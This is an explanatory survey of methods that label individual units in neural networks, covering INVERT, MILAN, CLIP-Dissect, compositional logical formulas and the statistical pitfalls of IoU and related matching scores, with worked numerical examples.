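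Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) filled such a gap in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. Their method, INVERT, had labelled a unit in an ImageNet classifier "African chameleon". Earlier research had shown that such classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks, so the team added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with a nearly perfect score. The unit also had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", which suggests that the network uses a watermark as evidence of a cardboard box. The original label would have hidden this flaw. However, researchers rarely know in advance what to look for, as this team did.

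### Whole-image labels

It took only 100 images to add the watermark concepts because INVERT uses one label per image instead of a mask. It averages a unit's activation map into a single number and tests whether this number tends to be higher when the concept is present. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). In simpler terms, it pairs every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it:

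AUC = pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation / all pairs

Suppose a unit's activation is 7 and 4 on two photographs of dogs, and 5, 2 and 1 on three other photographs. If each dog photograph is paired with each of the others, the dog has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit unrelated to dogs scores about 0.5. Computing AUC doesn't require choosing an activation threshold. AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, so a significance test can show whether the match might be due to chance.

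Whole-image labels are much more common than masks. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. They added 473 concepts without new labelling by looking up the classes' broader categories in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

The accuracy test used output units, whose correct label is the name of the class. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the units in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because a classifier's output units have no activation map and the masks came from rectangular boxes around the objects. The methods performed about equally in two networks that output a value for every pixel. In one, INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1%, and in the other both scored 95.2%.

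Because INVERT uses whole-image labels, it does not take into account where in an image a unit is active. If airplanes in the dataset always appeared against the sky, the method could not distinguish an airplane detector from a sky detector. AUC also tends to be higher for narrow concepts, which can make a label too specific. For one unit, a formula about recreational vehicles and two kinds of truck scored 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images, while a broader formula about motor vehicles and public transport scored 0.82. Researchers can get broader labels by setting a minimum share of images that a formula must cover.

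Someone still has to label the images. But the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of input, so it would work equally well on an agent's states if each state had true-or-false labels.

### Captions written for units

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They asked people to describe units instead of labelling images. This resembles the 2014 labelling by inspection, except that they used the descriptions to train a model that can then caption units in other networks.

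The team took about 20,000 units from seven networks and represented each by the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. Three people per unit wrote down what the regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions. A captioning model learned from them to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the words d. A language model learned p(d), the probability of the same words for any unit at all. MILAN generates a list of likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest score:

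score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost any unit. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" a probability of 0.04, while their general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.38, so the more specific description is chosen even though it is less likely as a caption.

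Because MILAN's output is free text, it can describe things for which Broden has no label, such as splashes of water. Hernandez and colleagues held out one network at a time and compared MILAN's descriptions of its units with those people had written, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. An ordinary captioning model without the penalty scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so more of the gain comes from the human descriptions than from the scoring rule.

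These numbers probably make MILAN look better than it is, since it learned to write in the annotators' style, while Network Dissection gives only single words. Hernandez and colleagues present the test as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that the method is reliable. MILAN made some severe errors on unfamiliar concepts, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add in *CoSy*, a paper on evaluating such descriptions, that comparisons of this kind cover only the images that activate a unit most strongly, as does labelling by inspection.

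MILAN needs neither labels for the probing images nor a vocabulary. But it assumes that people can see what a set of inputs has in common, and that the new network's inputs resemble those covered by the 60,000 descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng found that a version of MILAN trained only on descriptions from scene networks did worse on units for things like spiders.

### Image-text similarity

Oikarinen and Weng removed the need for any new human labels by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts from which it learned to convert both into vectors. The vectors of a photograph and a text are similar if the text fits the photograph. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, takes any collection of images and any list of words, and has three steps:

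1. CLIP converts each image i into a vector Iᵢ and each word j into a vector Tⱼ. The products Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ form a table of how well every word fits every image.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each unit, the method records the average of its activation map on each image.
3. The unit's label is the word whose column in the table best matches the unit's activations.

The table in step 1 has the same role as Broden's labels, but a model computes its entries, which are degrees of fit instead of zeros and ones.

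The choice of matching score in step 3 greatly affects accuracy. On the output units of an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, cosine similarity between the two columns found the correct class for only 15.9% of the units. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that this measure gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred score uses only the 100 most activating images. It is high if a word fits these images well but fits the top images of the layer's other units less well, much like the penalty in MILAN. This score raised accuracy to 95.0%.

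CLIP-Dissect also did better than Network Dissection on a scene classifier when both used Broden's images and vocabulary. Of the 267 output units whose class name appears in Broden, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection had access to the human labels. CLIP-Dissect took about four minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Hidden units are harder to test on because their correct labels are unknown. In Oikarinen and Weng's evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, the description was a good match for 65.5% on average.

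The choice of images still affects accuracy. When CLIP-Dissect used Broden's images instead of ImageNet's, its accuracy on the ImageNet classifier fell from 95.0% to 70.5%, and with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures, it fell to 46.2%. Some labels were correct even when the concept was absent from the images. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron detectors from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably both CLIP and the classifier represent these pictures as slightly more heron-like than the others. A method based on IoU cannot do this, because the intersection with an absent concept is always zero.

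Like INVERT, CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active. It also depends on CLIP having learned about the kind of input being used, so Oikarinen and Weng expect problems with specialised material such as astronomical images. Bykov and colleagues object more generally that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both explain one network using another that nobody fully understands. If a label is wrong, the fault may lie in either network.

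### Masks drawn by an open-vocabulary model

None of these three replacements supplies masks, which are needed to measure whether a unit is active in the part of an image where a concept appears. La Rosa and Gilpin get masks from open-vocabulary segmentation models. Unlike the segmentation model of 2020, these models take a list of words from the user and label each pixel with the word that fits it best. They build on networks like CLIP, so they can often outline things they never saw masks for in training.

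The user can supply several lists of concepts, such as whole objects, parts and colours. A pixel gets only one concept from each list but can have concepts from several lists, as in Broden. The method then divides a unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and searches for the logical formula with the best IoU in each range.

La Rosa and Gilpin first tested whether generated masks could replace human ones. They used a scene classifier with 512 units and the photographs and vocabulary of ADE20K, for which both kinds of mask are available. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.079 with generated masks and 0.070 with human masks. In the lowest range, it was 0.212 with generated masks and 0.219 with human masks. In a user study, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in each explanation appeared in the active regions, and both sets of explanations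 averaged 3.53 out of 5.

Each IoU measures agreement with a different set of masks, so a slightly higher value is not evidence of a better label. In the highest range, which matters most for the methods in the previous section, the explanations shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" in one and "video player" in the other. Others came from errors by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

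Generated masks help most with networks that lack suitable human masks, such as the bird classifier. With generated masks for the bird photographs, the average IoU in the highest range was 0.077, compared with 0.052 when La Rosa and Gilpin used human masks for the unrelated scenes. The new explanations contained species and colours instead of pool tables, and participants rated their relevance at 4.30 out of 5, up from 1.51.

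Users can also add concepts that the vocabulary lacks. One unit in the scene classifier seemed to detect shops or shop windows, but ADE20K has neither concept, and the best available label was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin added both, generated new masks and obtained an explanation with a higher IoU. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the search discards a concept that fits worse than the existing ones.

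The method still requires images that the segmentation model can segment. La Rosa and Gilpin also applied it only to convolutional units, whose activations have positions that can be compared with a mask. The method is still weak on visual patterns because researchers have mostly developed segmentation models to find objects. A user could now test Mu and Andreas's interpretation of their unit by adding "vertical rails" to the vocabulary, but the result would be informative only if the model could outline the rails reliably.

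## Describing a unit by a logical formula

The best-matching single concept in a vocabulary can still be a misleading label for a unit. Mu and Andreas studied a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. Network Dissection's procedure labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the unit responds to many kinds of sports fields, including bullrings.

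Mu and Andreas therefore used compositional explanations, which can combine several concepts. For unit 106, the IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and to 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept explanation covers bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings.

### Formulas and how to search for them

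A compositional explanation is a logical formula. Every concept in the vocabulary is a formula by itself, and AND, OR and NOT turn existing formulas into new ones. If L₁ and L₂ are formulas, their values at a pixel x determine the value of any combination:

(L₁ AND L₂)(x) = 1 if L₁(x) and L₂(x) are both 1, otherwise 0

(L₁ OR L₂)(x) = 1 if at least one of L₁(x) and L₂(x) is 1, otherwise 0

(NOT L₁)(x) = 1 if L₁(x) is 0, otherwise 0

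A formula adds one more column of zeros and ones to the table of concepts from the previous section. A computer can fill it in from the existing columns without new labels, and we can compare it with the unit's mask using IoU as before. The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, so Network Dissection is the special case where every formula has length 1.

The difficulty is the number of formulas. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts. If each new concept can join the formula by OR, AND or AND NOT, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of length 3. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas at each step:

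1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best. These ten form the beam.
2. Extend each formula in the beam by every concept in the vocabulary, using each logical operator. This gives about 33,000 candidates.
3. Compute the IoU of the candidates and keep the ten best as the new beam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum length, and return the formula with the highest IoU.

Suppose a unit is active at ten pixels. "Bullring" covers five pixels, four of them active, "pitch" covers six, three of them active, and "tennis court" covers four, two of them active. These three concepts don't overlap. "Railing" covers two pixels, both of them inactive and both on the pitch. With a beam of two instead of ten, the search goes as follows:

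| Length | Formulas in the beam | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bullring | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| | pitch | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| 2 | bullring OR pitch | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| | bullring OR tennis court | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| 3 | (bullring OR pitch) AND NOT railing | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| | (bullring OR pitch) OR tennis court | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| 4 | ((bullring OR pitch) AND NOT railing) OR tennis court | 9/14 = 0.64 |

OR raises the score by covering more of the active pixels, while AND NOT raises it by excluding inactive pixels that the formula would otherwise cover.

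### Results on a scene classifier

The average IoU over the ResNet-18's units rose from 0.059 with formulas of length 1 to 0.099 with formulas of length 10, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas brought little further improvement. Even at length 10, most of the pixels covered by either the formulas or the units' strongest activations are not covered by both. Mu and Andreas suggest that the mismatch could come from noise, mistakes by the units, or concepts missing from Broden.

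They also inspected 128 randomly chosen units to see whether the concepts in each formula belonged together. The examples in this table come from the same network:

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example of a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Similar things with related names | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | the formula for vertical rails |
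| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

The first three groups make up 69% of the units. The remaining 31% are polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. A well-known example, described in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A single label hides this variety. For example, Network Dissection labels the unit in the last row of the table a bookcase detector, although it also responds to fire stations.

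Polysemantic units are common in other networks too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites evidence that a network's random starting weights can also produce polysemantic units, even when the network has enough capacity for every feature.

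The 31% figure depends on human judgement, and it is not always clear whether a unit responds to one concept or several. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to airplanes and airports. One could count these as two concepts or as one concept related to aviation.

Longer formulas also distinguish units that share a label. At length 1, "pool table" was the best concept for 15 units, and only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit. At length 3, 97% of the formulas were unique, and at length 10 all were. Mu and Andreas interpret this as evidence that units are more specialised than their single labels suggest. They may be right, but with billions of possible formulas, small and unimportant differences between two units would also be enough to produce different formulas.

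Using the formulas to predict mistakes gives better evidence that they are informative. The unit for water that is not blue has a large weight for the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network classified it as a grotto, and so did other networks trained on the same scenes. Another unit supports the class "clean room" but also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", although only in the ResNet-18. These hand-picked cases do not show how often a formula leads to a correct prediction.

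### Sentence pairs instead of photographs

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to natural language inference. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They examined the 1,024 units of the last hidden layer, which is fully connected. Each unit outputs one number per sentence pair.

The probing dataset had 10,000 sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas built the concept vocabulary from the 2,000 most common words and a set of parts of speech, such as singular noun. Each word or part of speech gave two concepts, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis. Four more concepts indicated whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. A program can check all of these concepts, so nobody had to label the sentences by hand.

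Mu and Andreas counted a unit as active if its activation was above zero, because the layer's rectified linear function already sets many activations to exactly zero. They computed IoU over sentence pairs instead of pixels and left out units that were active for fewer than 500 pairs. They also added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in meaning.

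Many units turned out to follow crude rules about words:

- Unit 870 is active mainly when "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and it supports the answer "contradiction".
- Unit 15 is active when the hypothesis contains words such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and it also supports "contradiction".
- Unit 99 is active when the sentences share more than 75% of their words, and it supports the answer that the premise implies the hypothesis.

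Such rules often give the right answer on this dataset because of how people wrote its sentences. For example, unit 39 detects "nobody" in the hypothesis, a word strongly associated with contradiction. One example pairs a premise about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen with the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither implies nor contradicts. The network answered "contradiction", as expected from unit 39's formula.

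The scores are harder to interpret here than in the image experiment. Unit 473 had an IoU of 0.586, far above the scores for units 870, 15 and 99, but Mu and Andreas call its behaviour unclear. Its formula requires a premise with a noun and a hypothesis without three particular words. Most premises contain a noun, so the formula is probably true for most sentence pairs. It can therefore match a unit that is active most of the time without explaining much about what the unit does.

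This experiment needed only true-or-false predicates for each input, not pixels or human annotators. Text supplies these predicates with almost no extra work, because each word either appears in a sentence or doesn't, but deriving them from the continuous numbers in an agent's state takes more work.

### Explained units and accuracy

To test whether units that are easy to explain also make a network accurate, Mu and Andreas calculated each network's accuracy on the inputs for which a given unit was active, and compared it with the IoU of that unit's formula. The scene classifier tended to be more accurate when well-explained units were active (a correlation of 0.31), but the language network tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.60).

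The vocabularies probably account for the difference. Broden's concepts are objects and places that people considered relevant to a scene, so a unit that matches them is likely to detect something useful. A few words usually aren't enough to decide whether one sentence implies another, so a unit that is described well by a short formula about words has probably learned a shortcut. Consistent with this, the positive correlation for images became stronger with longer formulas, while the negative correlation for language was clearest with short ones.

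A high IoU therefore does not by itself show that a unit is good. The same would apply to an agent, where a unit that closely matches a simple predicate could reflect either a sensible rule or a shortcut that fails in unusual states.

### Weaker activations

For images, Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's activation threshold, so their formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the rest. They divided each unit's non-zero activations into the five ranges mentioned in the previous section using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. Each range gets its own mask and its own formula of length 3.

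They found that the weakest activations often carry no specific meaning. In the lowest range, the best formula was usually a combination of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred for many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got formulas of this kind in every range. They concluded that these are default answers, which the search returns when activations are essentially random, and called such ranges unspecialised. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18:

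| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Share of units with an unspecialised formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The scores are highest where the explanations are least informative. This is probably because the low ranges contain more pixels, which favours colours, as a looser threshold does in Network Dissection. So comparing average IoU across ranges, or between methods that use different ranges, can be misleading.

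In the higher ranges, formulas often became more specific as activation increased. Unit 455, for instance, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. In photographs, weaker activations often surround the object that causes the strongest ones. Other units respond to unrelated things in different ranges. The formulas for unit 368 include windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third.

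La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting a unit as polysemantic unless its formulas in all five activation ranges were related, and their paper describes the judgement as subjective. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a formula for the top 0.5% of activations makes most units look simpler than they are.

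### Searching for the best formula

Beam search may miss the best formula because it never returns to a partial formula it has dropped. In an example from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026), beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" for one unit, with an IoU of 0.036, but "(white AND table) OR sink" uses the same concepts and scores 0.040. To build the better formula one concept at a time, the search would have to keep a partial formula such as "white AND table", which it drops if enough other formulas of length 2 score higher.

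La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search over formulas that add concepts one at a time by OR, AND or AND NOT, using each concept at most once. It is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU up to a chosen length. For each partial formula, the algorithm estimates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could have. For example, if no extension of "table OR sink" can exceed 0.08 and another formula is certain to reach 0.09, the algorithm can discard every formula that begins with "table OR sink" without computing its score.

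To calculate these limits, the algorithm separates pixels that have only one concept from pixels that have several. For single-concept pixels, it can calculate the exact effect of adding a new concept to a formula. OR adds the new concept's pixels, AND removes every single-concept pixel, and AND NOT leaves the existing formula's pixels unchanged. For pixels with several concepts, the effect depends on how the masks overlap, so the algorithm calculates only a range. It checks the formulas with the highest upper limits first and stops when no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

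La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal search with a beam search on three scene classifiers. They used formulas of length 3 and the Broden dataset, whose concepts often overlap. The beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of the units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. They summarise this by saying that 10–40% of explanations are suboptimal.

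For the ResNet-18 units where the two searches found different formulas, the average IoU was only slightly lower with beam search (0.073) than with the optimal search (0.077). But in most cases the formulas differed in at least one concept, so a reader would have gotten a different idea of the unit.

The percentages also include ties, since both formulas had the same IoU in 2% to 27% of the cases, depending on the network. One such pair was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first seems to imply that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such ball pits. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because it implies nothing about them. Both formulas select the same pixels in this dataset, so choosing between them by IoU would require new photographs.

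The optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit of the ResNet-18, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search. A beam search guided by estimates took about two minutes, so it remains the practical choice for large networks. The optimal search also becomes slower when few inputs have only one concept, as in the language experiment, where each sentence contains many words. The same would happen with an agent's states if many predicates were true at once.

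### The cost of length

Even an optimal formula is only optimal for its length, and IoU nearly always favours a longer one. Let I be the number of pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true, and U the number where at least one of these holds. Now add a concept by OR that does not overlap with the formula. If the unit is active at i of the concept's pixels and inactive at the other e, the new score is

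IoU = (I + i) / (U + e)

This is higher than I/U whenever i/e is greater than I/U. For a formula with an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept raises the score if the unit is active at more than one pixel of the new concept for every 20 at which it is inactive. That threshold is about ten times the unit's activation rate of 0.5% across the whole dataset, so the search doesn't add concepts at random. But it may add a concept even if the unit is inactive at more than nine-tenths of that concept's pixels.

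*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposed a second score to balance this. Among images that contain what the formula describes, detection accuracy is the share in which the unit's active region overlaps with it. Adding a concept with OR usually raises this share only if the unit detects the new concept more reliably than those already in the formula.

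Whether formulas improve on single labels depends on the score. In the ResNet-18, the formula of length 3 had a higher IoU than the single label in 99.8% of units, but the single label had higher detection accuracy in 56% of units (38% in an AlexNet). Detection accuracy is also biased, because it does not count images where the unit is active without the concept. A concept that appears in only one image gets a perfect score if the unit detects it there.

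For this reason, Makinwa and colleagues found detection accuracy more useful for deciding when to stop than for choosing the formula. They let the beam search pick formulas by IoU and stopped it once detection accuracy no longer improved. With this rule, 245 of the 512 units in the ResNet-18 were left with a single concept. For 179 of these, they judged that this concept already captured what the longer formula listed.

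Whether longer formulas do better also depends on the score. Bykov and colleagues used AUC, which favours narrow concepts, and found that longer formulas helped only when they required the explanation to cover a minimum share of the images.

A reader cannot tell from any score whether a long OR stands for one idea or is just a list. "Vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" and "fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit" have the same logical form. A reader can summarise the first as fields of plants, but the formula does not contain that summary. Mu and Andreas judged the unit described by the second formula to be polysemantic.

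Comparing IoU as the formula gets longer can suggest which added concepts help explain a unit. For the unit that responds to fields of plants, IoU rose from 0.057 with one concept to 0.127 with three, so the two extra concepts explain a good deal. For the other unit, IoU rose only from 0.053 to 0.058 over the same lengths, and reached 0.060 with ten concepts.

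## What a high matching score does and does not show

A higher IoU does not always mean a better explanation. Unit 473 of the language network had an IoU of 0.586, yet Mu and Andreas found its behaviour unclear, while the airplane detector in the scene classifier had an IoU of only 0.09. This is partly because IoU depends on how often the unit is active and how often the concept occurs, as well as on how closely the two agree.

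### How IoU depends on frequency

Let p be the share of inputs on which a unit is active, q the share in which the concept is present, and r the share in which both are the case. For a convolutional unit, each image location counts as an input. Then

IoU = r / (p + q − r)

A concept that is always true has q = 1 and r = p, so its score is p. For example, if unit 473 were active for 58.6% of the sentence pairs, the description "contains a word" would score 0.586.

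If a unit and a concept have nothing to do with each other, they coincide only by chance. In that case r = pq, and

IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that this is the expected score for two independent lists of zeros and ones. They needed the result to judge whether two species live on the same islands more often than they would by chance.

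If the concept is more common than the unit's activity, the highest possible score is p/q, because the overlap r cannot be larger than p.

| Unit active (p) | Concept present (q) | Expected IoU if unrelated | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.0048 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 |

With Network Dissection's activation threshold of 0.5%, no concept that covers more than 12.5% of locations can pass the cut-off of 0.04. Suppose a concept covers a fifth of all locations and a unit is active only there. The unit is never wrong when it is active, but its IoU is at most 0.025, so it doesn't count as a detector. The looser threshold of 1% in the 2020 version raises the limit from 12.5% to 25%. (These limits are approximate, because the method counts only images with labels from the concept's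 category, where a unit may be active slightly more or less often.)

A fixed threshold also helps by limiting the score expected by chance. When p is 0.005, the expected score of an unrelated concept is at most 0.005, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times what chance would give. The language network and the lander network have no such low limit, because their units count as active whenever the output exceeds zero, so p can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

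For a given unit, the chance score rises with q, the share of inputs that a description covers. If the unit's activations are essentially random, a search for the highest IoU will therefore tend to return the description that covers the most inputs. This probably explains why units in untrained image networks were matched with formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", in which each OR adds pixels.

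### Correcting for chance

An IoU is hard to interpret without p, q and the score expected by chance, which Chung and colleagues subtract from the observed score. An IoU of 0.40 is only 0.07 above chance if the unit and the concept are each present in half of the inputs. An IoU of 0.09 is 0.085 above chance if each is present in 1% of them.

Chung and colleagues also provide a significance test. Write a = pq for the share of inputs in which both would be present by chance, and b = p + q − 2pq for the share in which exactly one would be. With m independent inputs, the chance score has a standard error of about σ/√m, where

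σ² = ab / (a + b)³

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of 1 − b, which does not follow from the paper's derivation.) For p = q = 0.5 and 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.005. A score of 0.35 would be about three standard errors above the expected 0.33 and so statistically significant, even though the concept and the unit are almost unrelated.

The test also makes matches in neural networks look more certain than they are. It assumes independent samples, but neighbouring pixels and consecutive states of a lander are far from independent. It is also designed for a single pair, whereas a search reports the best match among a thousand concepts or billions of formulas, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Shuffling the unit's activations between images or rollouts and repeating the whole search is a simple way to measure how high the best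 score gets by chance.

### Scores that overlook errors

IoU is one of many scores that researchers use to compare units with concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 of them into one framework, NeuronEval. Each score is a function of two lists, the unit's activation on every input and the concept's presence in every input. Studies also differ in which inputs they use, where the concept labels come from, and whether the labels cover whole inputs or parts of them.

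The unit that is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, shows why the choice of score matters. Recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the unit is active. (Some papers swap these names. What the 2014 study of object detectors called precision is recall here.)

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
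|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from the narrower "dog" and "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on this problem, both of which alter a unit's correct concept labels. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They ran the tests on vision and language networks and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

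| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), F1, IoU |
| Fail when the concept is too narrow | Precision, difference in mean activation, AUC as INVERT calculates it |
| Fail when the concept is too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC with the roles of unit and concept swapped |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |

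F1 combines precision and recall and equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The table leaves out a few variants and two scores with inconclusive results. One of those two, a version of the score behind MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, passed or failed depending on its settings.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and the concept is present in exactly those 10. If ten other inputs are wrongly given the label, accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and label agree, falls only from 1 to 0.999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Suppose instead that five of the original ten labels are missing. IoU again falls to 0.5, but INVERT's AUC, which compares each of the five labelled inputs with each of the 9,995 others, is 0.9997 because only five of those others are as active as the labelled ones. Scores like accuracy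 and AUC stay high because they count the thousands of inputs where the unit is inactive and the label is absent. When a concept is present in more than about 10% of inputs, extra labels noticeably lower every score except recall.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using units with a known meaning, mostly output units. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing activations to zeros and ones. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, but in a separate check its performance fell sharply when they added a constant to all activations, which makes no real difference to what the units represent.

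IoU passes both tests because they compare different labels for the same unit, so p stays fixed. Passing them does not make IoU values comparable between units. Correlation is better for comparing units because its expected value is zero for any unrelated concept. If a unit is active on 90% of inputs and a concept is independently present in 90%, their IoU is 0.82 but their correlation is 0. Frequency still limits how high correlation can go, however. It cannot exceed 0.19 for a unit active on 0.5% of inputs and a concept present in 12.5% of them.

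### Are the units really detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object that common scores make units look far more selective than they are. One such score compares a unit's average activation on images of one class, μ₁, with its average on all other images, μ₂:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one in ten lighthouse images and one in a thousand other images, and 0 for the rest. Its average output is 1 for lighthouses and 0.01 for other images, so its selectivity is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, even though it misses 90% of lighthouses.

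Gale and colleagues recorded the responses of more than 5,000 units in an AlexNet to about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Even the most selective units missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. So did units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work using Network Dissection had described as object detectors. Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of such networks do not learn object detectors.

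Base rates make this result less surprising. Unit 150 distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, but only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit exceeds its threshold on 85.6% of airplane images and stays below it on 85.6% of the others, and all classes are equally common, only about 1.2% of the images above the threshold show an airplane. Such an image is still about six times as likely to show an airplane as one chosen at random. The evidence is therefore stronger against calling the unit a "detector" than against the claim that the unit and the concept are related.

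### Testing a label on generated images

Another way to check a label is to make new images that fit it. Kopf and colleagues do this with a method called CoSy:

1. A text-to-image model generates a set of images, typically 50, from the label.
2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs. CoSy averages the unit's activation map over each image.
3. CoSy computes an AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation. It also computes the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

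Kopf and colleagues first tried this on the output units of four ImageNet classifiers, whose correct labels are known. The correct labels averaged AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges of responses overlapped widely.

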